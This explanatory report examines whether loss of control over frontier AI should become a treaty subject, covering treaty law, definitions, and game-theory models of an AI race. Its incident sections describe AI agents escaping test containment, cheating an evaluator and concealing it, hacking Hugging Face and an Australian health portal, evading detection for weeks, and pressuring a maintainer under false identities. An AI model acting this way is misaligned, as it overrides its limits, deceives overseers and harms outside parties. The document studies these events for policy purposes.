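# Loss of control over advanced AI as a subject for treaties: international agreements on frontier AI and dual-use research

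## Frontier AI and the kinds of agreement states make

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write and run software or explain a medical scan, while older AI systems each did a single job, such as reading number plates. Some researchers, officials and developers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. States have made treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and people who share this fear often ask for one about frontier AI. What such a treaty could do depends on how companies build the models and how states bind themselves.

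### Models, chips and weights

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers. In training, a program repeatedly runs the model on huge amounts of text, images and practice tasks and nudges the numbers towards values that give better answers. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

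Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A leading AI chip of 2023 can do about a million billion (10^15) operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure measures the computation used in training, but it is only a loose guide to a model's ability, because better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

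Few companies can pay to develop frontier AI. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Google runs its DeepMind laboratory from London, and Mistral, a smaller developer, is in France. An agreement on frontier AI that left out either the United States or China would therefore miss much of the field. Most of the developers are private firms, which matters because treaties are made between states. A model that leads the field one year is ordinary a year or two later, so a rule that simply named "frontier AI" would cover different models each year.

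Dual-use goods, software, knowledge and research can serve both peaceful purposes and harmful or military ones. AI chips are a clear example, since the same chips can train a model that designs medicines and a model that breaks into computers.

### What a treaty is

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for making treaties, though it covers only those between states. Its English text is in *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969) on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its name and whether it consists of one document or several. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties,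 international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. A company fails the second test, so a treaty can restrain a developer only if the state where the developer works passes and enforces a law.

An agreement's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between the United Kingdom and China, is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development is not.

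Negotiating states adopt a treaty's text by the consent of all of them or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote unless the conference chooses another rule. Their representatives then sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for that, as many routine agreements between two countries do. More important treaties usually also require ratification, a later act by which the state formally consents to be bound. According to the United Nations guide, the interval gives governments time to win approval at home and to pass the laws that will give the treaty effect there. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

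Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not become a party. The United States gave such notice in 2002, when it told the UN that it would not join the International Criminal Court.

The United States has also signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention itself. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* dates its signature to April 1970 and lists Russia (then the Soviet Union) as acceding in 1986 and China in 1997. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook for judges from the American Society of International Law, quotes the State Department's view that many of the Convention's provisions are customary international law, meaning rules that bind states through their settled practice whether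 or not they have signed anything. The United States and China would therefore negotiate an AI treaty under much the same rules.

A treaty enters into force on the terms set out in its text or, if the text sets none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Most multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require ratification by particular kinds of state. The drafters of an AI treaty could require ratification by the states that host the leading developers. None of those states would then be bound without the others, but each could keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it. If states want to act sooner, Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them agree to apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime.

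A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot use its national law to justify a failure to perform. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. An agreement meant to keep every country from building something would therefore bind only the countries that consent to it.

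A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Algeria joined the Convention itself in 1988 with a reservation that no one could bring it before the International Court of Justice under the Convention without its agreement. The Netherlands objected and declared that a large group of articles would not apply between the two countries. A treaty with many parties can still function with such exceptions. But Article 20 requires every party to agree to a reservation when a treaty is among a few states and each consents only because all the others accept the whole treaty. This rule would probably apply to a pact between the main AI powers.

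Most treaties have a withdrawal clause, and a state that follows it leaves lawfully. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 60 lets a party suspend a treaty for itself when another party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, if the treaty is of a type where one party's violation radically changes the position of all the rest. Arms limits are a clear example, since a state that keeps to a limit after its rival has broken it may be in danger. Under Article 62, a state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it affects an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. A government that signed an AI treaty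 knowing that the technology was moving fast would have trouble arguing that it had not foreseen a fast change.

Updating a treaty is also slow, because an amendment binds only the parties that accept it unless the text provides otherwise. Two versions can therefore be in force at once among different groups of states.

### Commitments, resolutions, decisions and laws

Many of the agreements governments sign are political commitments rather than treaties. A political commitment is a declaration or pledge that does not legally bind the states or companies that make it. If a state breaks one, others can complain, retaliate diplomatically or stop trusting it, but they have no legal claim against it.

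Telling binding agreements from non-binding ones can be hard enough that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, has worked on the question since 2023. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, set out the first five draft conclusions in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, quotes the definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations which, as such, "does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended, and an express statement that it is not binding is, in the draft's phrase, "normally sufficient" to show their intention. Some members wanted to go further and formally presume that a text with such a statement is not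 binding. Others objected that the rest of the document might contradict the disclaimer, for example by including a procedure for settling legal disputes. Fife explained that each agreement needs its own assessment and pointed to the case between Somalia and Kenya at the International Court of Justice, in which the court held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

States sometimes prefer to leave it unclear whether a text is binding. During talks on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War text on borders, security and human rights in Europe, the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania opposed an explicit statement that it was not a treaty, according to a footnote in *Twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements*. Other texts combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova reports that the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, on piracy and crime at sea, describes itself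 as non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance.

Governments could agree that a developer must notify its government before starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP. If they put this rule in a treaty, each party would have an obligation to the others to make its developers comply, whereas the same wording in a joint declaration would express an intention.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, could adopt the rule as a resolution, but this would not bind any government, even if the majority were enormous. The Charter gives the Assembly the power to "make recommendations" (extracts in United Nations, 2016). Resolutions can still gain legal weight later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1948, was not meant as law, but according to the United Nations guide, its provisions may have reflected customary law or become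 part of it.

The Security Council has more power, because Article 25 of the Charter requires all UN members to carry out its decisions, including members that had no say in them. On the strict reading in Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law*, this duty covers only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The United Nations record of the Council's practice from 1985 to 1999 lists four resolutions that explicitly invoked Article 25, three of which stressed Iraq's duty to comply. The Council could in principle impose the notification rule on all UN members. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom each hold a veto, so the two leading AI powers can block any decision against themselves.

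Of these instruments, only a national law acts directly on a developer. A parliament can require the notification, fine a company that fails to give it and send officials to inspect the data centre. But it can also repeal the law the next year without other countries' consent, and it mostly cannot regulate a rival country's developers.

### From agenda item to treaty in force

A danger usually passes through several stages before a treaty governs it, and it can stop at any of them.

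1. A government puts it on an international agenda. In 1967 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to take up the future of the deep seabed. The Convention on the Law of the Sea, which grew out of that request, opened for signature in 1982 and entered into force in 1994.
2. States issue a political declaration. At Rio in 1992 they declared principles on environment and development, and the United Nations guide cites the result as a case where governments chose the word "declaration" to avoid binding obligations.
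3. States give negotiators a mandate to write a treaty. The UN Environment Assembly did so for plastic pollution in March 2022, with the end of 2024 as the target. Sessions in Busan in December 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without an agreed text.
4. States sign a text. In 1986 they signed a second Vienna Convention, for treaties with international organisations. It needs 35 states to ratify or accede, and in October 2026 it has 34, so after forty years it is still not in force.
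5. The treaty enters into force. The Minamata Convention on mercury, a metal that poisons the nervous system, did so in 2017, four years after signature, once fifty states had ratified it.
6. The parties comply. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they have ended nearly all production of the gases that destroy the ozone layer.

Even the last of these cases involved a breach. In 2018 scientists who sample the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Later work traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The parties could detect the breach because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone can measure it.

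Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. They may use inspectors, satellites and other instruments, or records that each party hands over.

The stages need not come in this order, and states can split the work between agreements. To protect the ozone layer, they agreed in 1985 on a framework convention that set general aims, then added specific limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. This lets governments commit to addressing a problem before they agree on limits.

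The phrase "treaty-level concern" can mean either that states discuss a danger as something a treaty might address or that a treaty in force regulates it. Plastic pollution fits only the first meaning, while mercury fits both. People who agree on what governments have said and signed on AI can therefore still disagree about whether loss of control has become a treaty-level concern.

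## Loss of control: what it means and what has been observed

Two international groups of experts have defined loss of control, the first much more strictly than the second. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the subject on 21 September 2026. The press release for that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system".

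Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a long series of steps with little supervision, keeps working for an hour after its operator orders it to stop, until a technician unplugs the machine. Under the Panel's wording, the operator had arguably lost control for that hour, but under Bengio and colleagues' wording the operator had not, because control was easy to regain. The Panel's wording is close to the plain sense of the phrase, which is that people cannot readily stop or correct a system. The more serious event that Bengio and colleagues describe is better called an irreversible loss of control.

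Neither definition depends on whether the system is conscious or wishes anyone harm. Bengio and colleagues describe even deception by its observable effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

### Neighbouring dangers

In misuse, the AI system is under the control of a person who deliberately uses it to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a model write scam messages.

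An ordinary malfunction is a mistake. Models have, for example, invented precedents in legal briefs and given patients wrong medical information. The UN brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains why loss of control is a harder problem. Developers can often reduce random errors by making a system more competent. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases where a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Greater competence does not fix misalignment and can make matters worse, because the system pursues the bad goal more effectively.

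A security breach is an attack on a computer system or the information in it. It can overlap with loss of control, since an AI agent that has escaped its limits may break into someone else's computers.

People can also gradually come to depend on AI so much that they stop making important decisions themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind, in which a system undermines oversight. A treaty would have trouble covering the passive kind, because no single event marks its start and people choose each step towards it.

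The International AI Safety Report names three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as long-term planning, evading monitors and copying themselves. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways. And people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

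Seven months later Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel, said that all three conditions had "come together in a real system, not a laboratory" over the summer. The two statements are compatible if the conditions can be met to different degrees. Agents can be capable enough to escape one company's supervision for a few weeks but far from capable enough to escape everyone's supervision permanently.

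### The Hugging Face breach

Bengio was referring to agents at OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* dates their activity to cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got past network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

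They seem to have done this because of the test. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that some 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but assumed that a scorer would read their working and mark them down for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how this scorer worked, though it did not exist. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and a minority refused to take part.

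METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cautioned beforehand that METR's review would be brief and would answer specific questions rather than trace root causes. There is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why training produced agents that would do it.

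People did stop the models, but Hugging Face acted before OpenAI, the developer. According to the timeline in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the models began trying to leave the test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, while OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. Earlier activity had gone unnoticed for longer. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes agents that gained control over sensitive systems at both companies and handed their efforts on to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks.

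The damage was small. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

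This incident was a loss of control under the Panel's definition, since OpenAI could not constrain or stop agents it did not know had escaped. It did not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control within weeks and with bearable losses. It is also not the best example of a danger that crosses borders, because the agents went from one American company's network to another's. Hugging Face is a New York company with an office in Paris.

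OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the case mainly as a security issue and later understood that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. It also calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the case to a malfunction. A program wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view. The same event has therefore been described as a breach, a malfunction and a loss of control, and each label could bring different duties under a treaty.

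### The other cases of 2026

The clearest cross-border case was in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. Australia's prime minister disclosed it in New York on 23 September, the day the UN Security Council met on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the target as a government health statistics database. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, identifies it as the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs public health insurance payments. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the access, too late for anyone there to interrupt it.

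Anthropic's agents intruded on three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model also published a malicious software package, which a security vendor and 14 other systems installed. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, the test machines were connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. This makes the case weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's, though it was no better for the organisations affected. On 18 July another Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the company did not notice for 72 days.

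Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Meta has also disclosed cases. A TechRadar article counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised action that the four companies disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the action reached an outside party. The writer's own tally of documented instances is over 80. He sells security products, and the companies decide what to report, so neither number measures how often unauthorised action occurs.

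In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with real internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute found no real-world harm. Because some safeguards were deliberately switched off, the 10 in 122 figure does not show how often products on sale would fail.

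On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Several had happened in regular use rather than in testing. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

In these cases, agents from several developers took serious actions that nobody had told them to take, and at least one reached a foreign government's system. None of the cases was a lasting loss of control, since no agent carried on for long after people had found it and begun trying to stop it. But detection failed repeatedly, which matters for the definition because people cannot stop an agent whose activity they have not noticed.

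### How far the evidence reaches

Paul Christiano thinks that AI takeover, the most extreme form of irreversible loss of control, may be close. He defines it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, was head of safety at the US government's main AI centre from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke for himself when he discussed AI takeover in the Hinton Lectures in Canada in November 2026.

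Christiano sees a high risk of such a takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the chance is much lower because he expects people to be more careful, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He says these numbers are not based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

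Christiano argues that because training rewards high scores, models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face case followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano and his critics disagree about how likely agents are to take those two further steps, and no incident of 2026 settles the question.

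Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the same month that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He meant events like the one at OpenAI, where agents took over part of the company's computing infrastructure. A reader can accept his statement and still doubt Christiano's forecast, because the events Russell described only have to meet the Panel's definition of loss of control.

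Many specialists find the cases less alarming. The security company Recorded Future stresses that most of the techniques were familiar from attacks by human hackers. The consultancy Forrester treats the case as a failure of security engineering, in which models with reduced refusals pursued a goal that rewarded exploitation, and neither the test nor its enclosure contained them. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, OpenAI's August report also blamed a combination of more capable agents, weak containment and incentives that put finishing the task first, rather than a model simply "going rogue". If this is the whole explanation, better isolation and monitoring should fix most of the problem, and governments could require them under ordinary safety law.

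The Social Europe article goes further and argues that the agents had no agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals, because everything they did served a task that OpenAI had set. It concludes that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals. The UN brief concludes from the same facts that the agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned, which was to cheat on the evaluation. This dispute matters less for a treaty than it may seem, because a system that breaks into a foreign ministry to complete its assigned task is as hard to stop as one pursuing its own goals.

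Bengio and colleagues report that some experts also reject the long-term danger, arguing either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The events of 2026 count against relying on the monitoring that companies had then. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that reading a model's written reasoning, currently the central hope for oversight, offers little practical protection, because noticing a problem in one record is much easier than raising the alarm across millions of records. Someone who doubts the danger can fairly answer that OpenAI monitored badly and could do better.

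The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes both readings seriously. Its default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal the violations. If so, safeguards designed today may fail against agents that can understand and plan around them. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. This assessment seems to fit the evidence so far.

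### What a treaty text would need

Treaty drafters need a definition of "loss of control" that officials in different countries would apply in the same way to the same facts. Neither expert definition meets this need well. Under the first, people "cannot reliably" stop a system, so an inspector would have to judge what would happen in situations that have not yet arisen. The second requires that regaining control be impossible, which no one could establish without first trying everything, and by then a treaty would be of little use.

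American agencies have written a narrower definition. On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. They use the term "SI control incident" because an executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes such an incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the controls that maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system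 or its information is the target. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, which probably describes the email scripts that OpenAI's agent wrote but never ran.

A control incident is easier to define because it is a past event that leaves records. Investigators can compare the agent's instructions with its logged actions. They don't have to decide whether the agent had goals of its own or whether people could eventually have stopped it.

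The American wording would still need changes before it could be used in a treaty. It measures an agent against limits that its operator chose, so a developer that gave its agents very broad permissions would have fewer incidents to report. States would have to agree on some limits that apply whatever the operator allows, and an obvious candidate is a ban on entering another country's government systems. They would also have to define how serious an action must be to count as "significant".

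Excluding actions directed by an adversary keeps misuse out of the definition, but a government embarrassed by an incident could blame unknown hackers. The text would therefore have to require developers to keep logs showing who gave which instructions. A TechRadar article objects that the exclusion also leaves out agents that an outsider has hijacked, although their victims suffer the same harm.

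The definition must also cover training and testing, where most of the known cases arose. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. A treaty that copied this exemption would not cover the most serious incident on record.

With those repairs, a treaty could name loss of control in its preamble as the danger it aims to prevent, and make control incidents the trigger for its duties. If one of those duties had been to notify any affected state within a few days, Australia would have heard about the access to its health portal by the end of June or soon after, instead of 84 days later.

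## The argument that loss of control needs a treaty, premise by premise

People who call for a treaty often argue at length that advanced AI is dangerous but say much less about why a treaty is the answer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points to this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly defend the claim that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe. The case for a treaty needs two more claims, which they argue far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now.

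A fuller version of the argument has five premises.

1. Loss of control is a serious possibility.
2. Its harm would cross borders.
3. No state can prevent it alone, because others could still cause it.
4. Political commitments and national laws will not restrain states and firms that compete.
5. States could keep a binding agreement, and it would do more good than harm.

Therefore, states should make loss of control the subject of a treaty.

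"Loss of control" has to mean the same thing in every premise. The events of 2026 have already proved the first premise if the term covers agents that escape supervision for a few weeks, but a state can do a lot about such agents through its own safety law. If the term means an irreversible loss, no state could rely on its own caution, but the first premise becomes a disputed forecast. An advocate who supports the first premise with the Hugging Face breach and the third with human extinction is using the term in both senses.

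### A serious possibility

The dispute is about irreversible loss. Besides the incidents and Christiano's argument about training, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect trouble. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more power and resources and nobody switches it off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, even if it had no hostility toward people.

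The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Like Christiano's numbers, these answers are opinions, but they are enough to support the premise, which is only that there is "a serious possibility".

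### Harm across borders

An agent can reach any computer on an open network, as Australia learned in June, and anyone can copy model weights to another country in hours. A system trying to evade its developer might also look for help abroad. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI system sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promises them world domination.

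Many harms that cross borders do not need much of a treaty. States mostly deal with email fraud, for example, through their own police and some cooperation. Loss-of-control incidents that people can contain are similar, and a duty to warn the affected state might be enough for them. An irreversible loss of control is different because the police could not put things right afterwards. Other countries would escape the effects only if a system too strong for the country that built it stayed within that country.

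### One careful state is not enough

MIRI, a Californian research institute that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, takes the strongest position. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, a ban in one country would not protect even that country.

The premise also holds on milder assumptions. When several actors can each take a risky step, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous design safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

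Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that one state could prevent the disaster by winning the AI race. The United States would get far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far ahead. They add that Washington would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little interest in that so far. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the plan defeats itself. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a rival that is clearly losing has reason to attack the data centres. If the rival holds off because it still expects to win, it must be close behind, so the leader doesn't have enough of a lead to use for safety.

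A better objection is that prevention requires the cooperation of only a few states, not all of them. Few countries host frontier developers or make advanced chips, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger for now. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let other actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore commits its parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development anywhere.

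### A game between two states

Game theory can show when states that fear one another would still hold back. Suppose two equally advanced states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs here are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If at least one races, people lose control with probability p, and then each state gets −20. If people keep control, a state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race and people keep control, each gets 1, since both have spent heavily and neither can count on an advantage.

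| What the states do | Payoff if people keep control | Payoff if people lose control | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | cannot happen | 3 |
| This state races alone | 5 | −20 | 5 − 25p |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | −20 | −20p |
| Both race | 1 | −20 | 1 − 21p |

Racing alone, for instance, yields 5 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, so its expected value is 5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p.

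If its rival races, a state does better to race too, because 1 − 21p is greater than −20p for every p below 1. The danger exists either way, and racing at least avoids defeat. If its rival holds back, racing alone beats shared restraint only if 5 − 25p is greater than 3, which requires p to be below 0.08.

When p is below 0.08, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. At p = 0.05, racing alone yields 3.75, compared with 3 for each state under mutual restraint, but if both race, each gets −0.05. Above 0.08, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone. At p = 0.10, racing alone yields only 2.5. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, at −1.1 each, so each state needs assurance that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this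 an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

The assurance need not be complete. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least (1 − p)/(24p − 1). This threshold is 64 per cent when p = 0.10 and 21 per cent when p = 0.20.

Published models show the same switch. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and reaching it second is worth B. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, and x is the chance that a country at normal pace beats an accelerating rival. The countries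 are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, both keeping to the normal pace is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The 0.08 threshold depends on the assumed payoffs. It is the extra gain from racing alone (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing control (5 + 20). If winning were worth 15, the threshold would rise to 0.34, and if losing control were worth −100, it would fall to about 0.02. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of mutual restraint at zero, so the threshold depends only on how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the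 threshold is 10 per cent, and at 99 times it is 1 per cent.

A state that fears defeat needs more assurance that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it races. In the game above, a state with that attitude would value defeat at −20 instead of 0. The threshold would stay at 0.08, but at p = 0.10 the state would have to be 97 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself, up from 64 per cent.

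States that disagree about p expect different payoffs from the same choices. Suppose one government puts p at 0.02 and the other at 0.20. The sceptical government gets 4.5 by racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried government would much prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the other will race, and by its own estimate racing too (−3.2) is slightly better than holding back alone (−4). Both therefore race. A promise of restraint from the worried government would not help, because the sceptic would race even if it believed the promise. The sceptic would hold back only if it raised its estimate of p or faced a penalty that cut its payoff from racing by more than 1.5. Abraham and colleagues likewise make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the risk as well as on ways to verify restraint.

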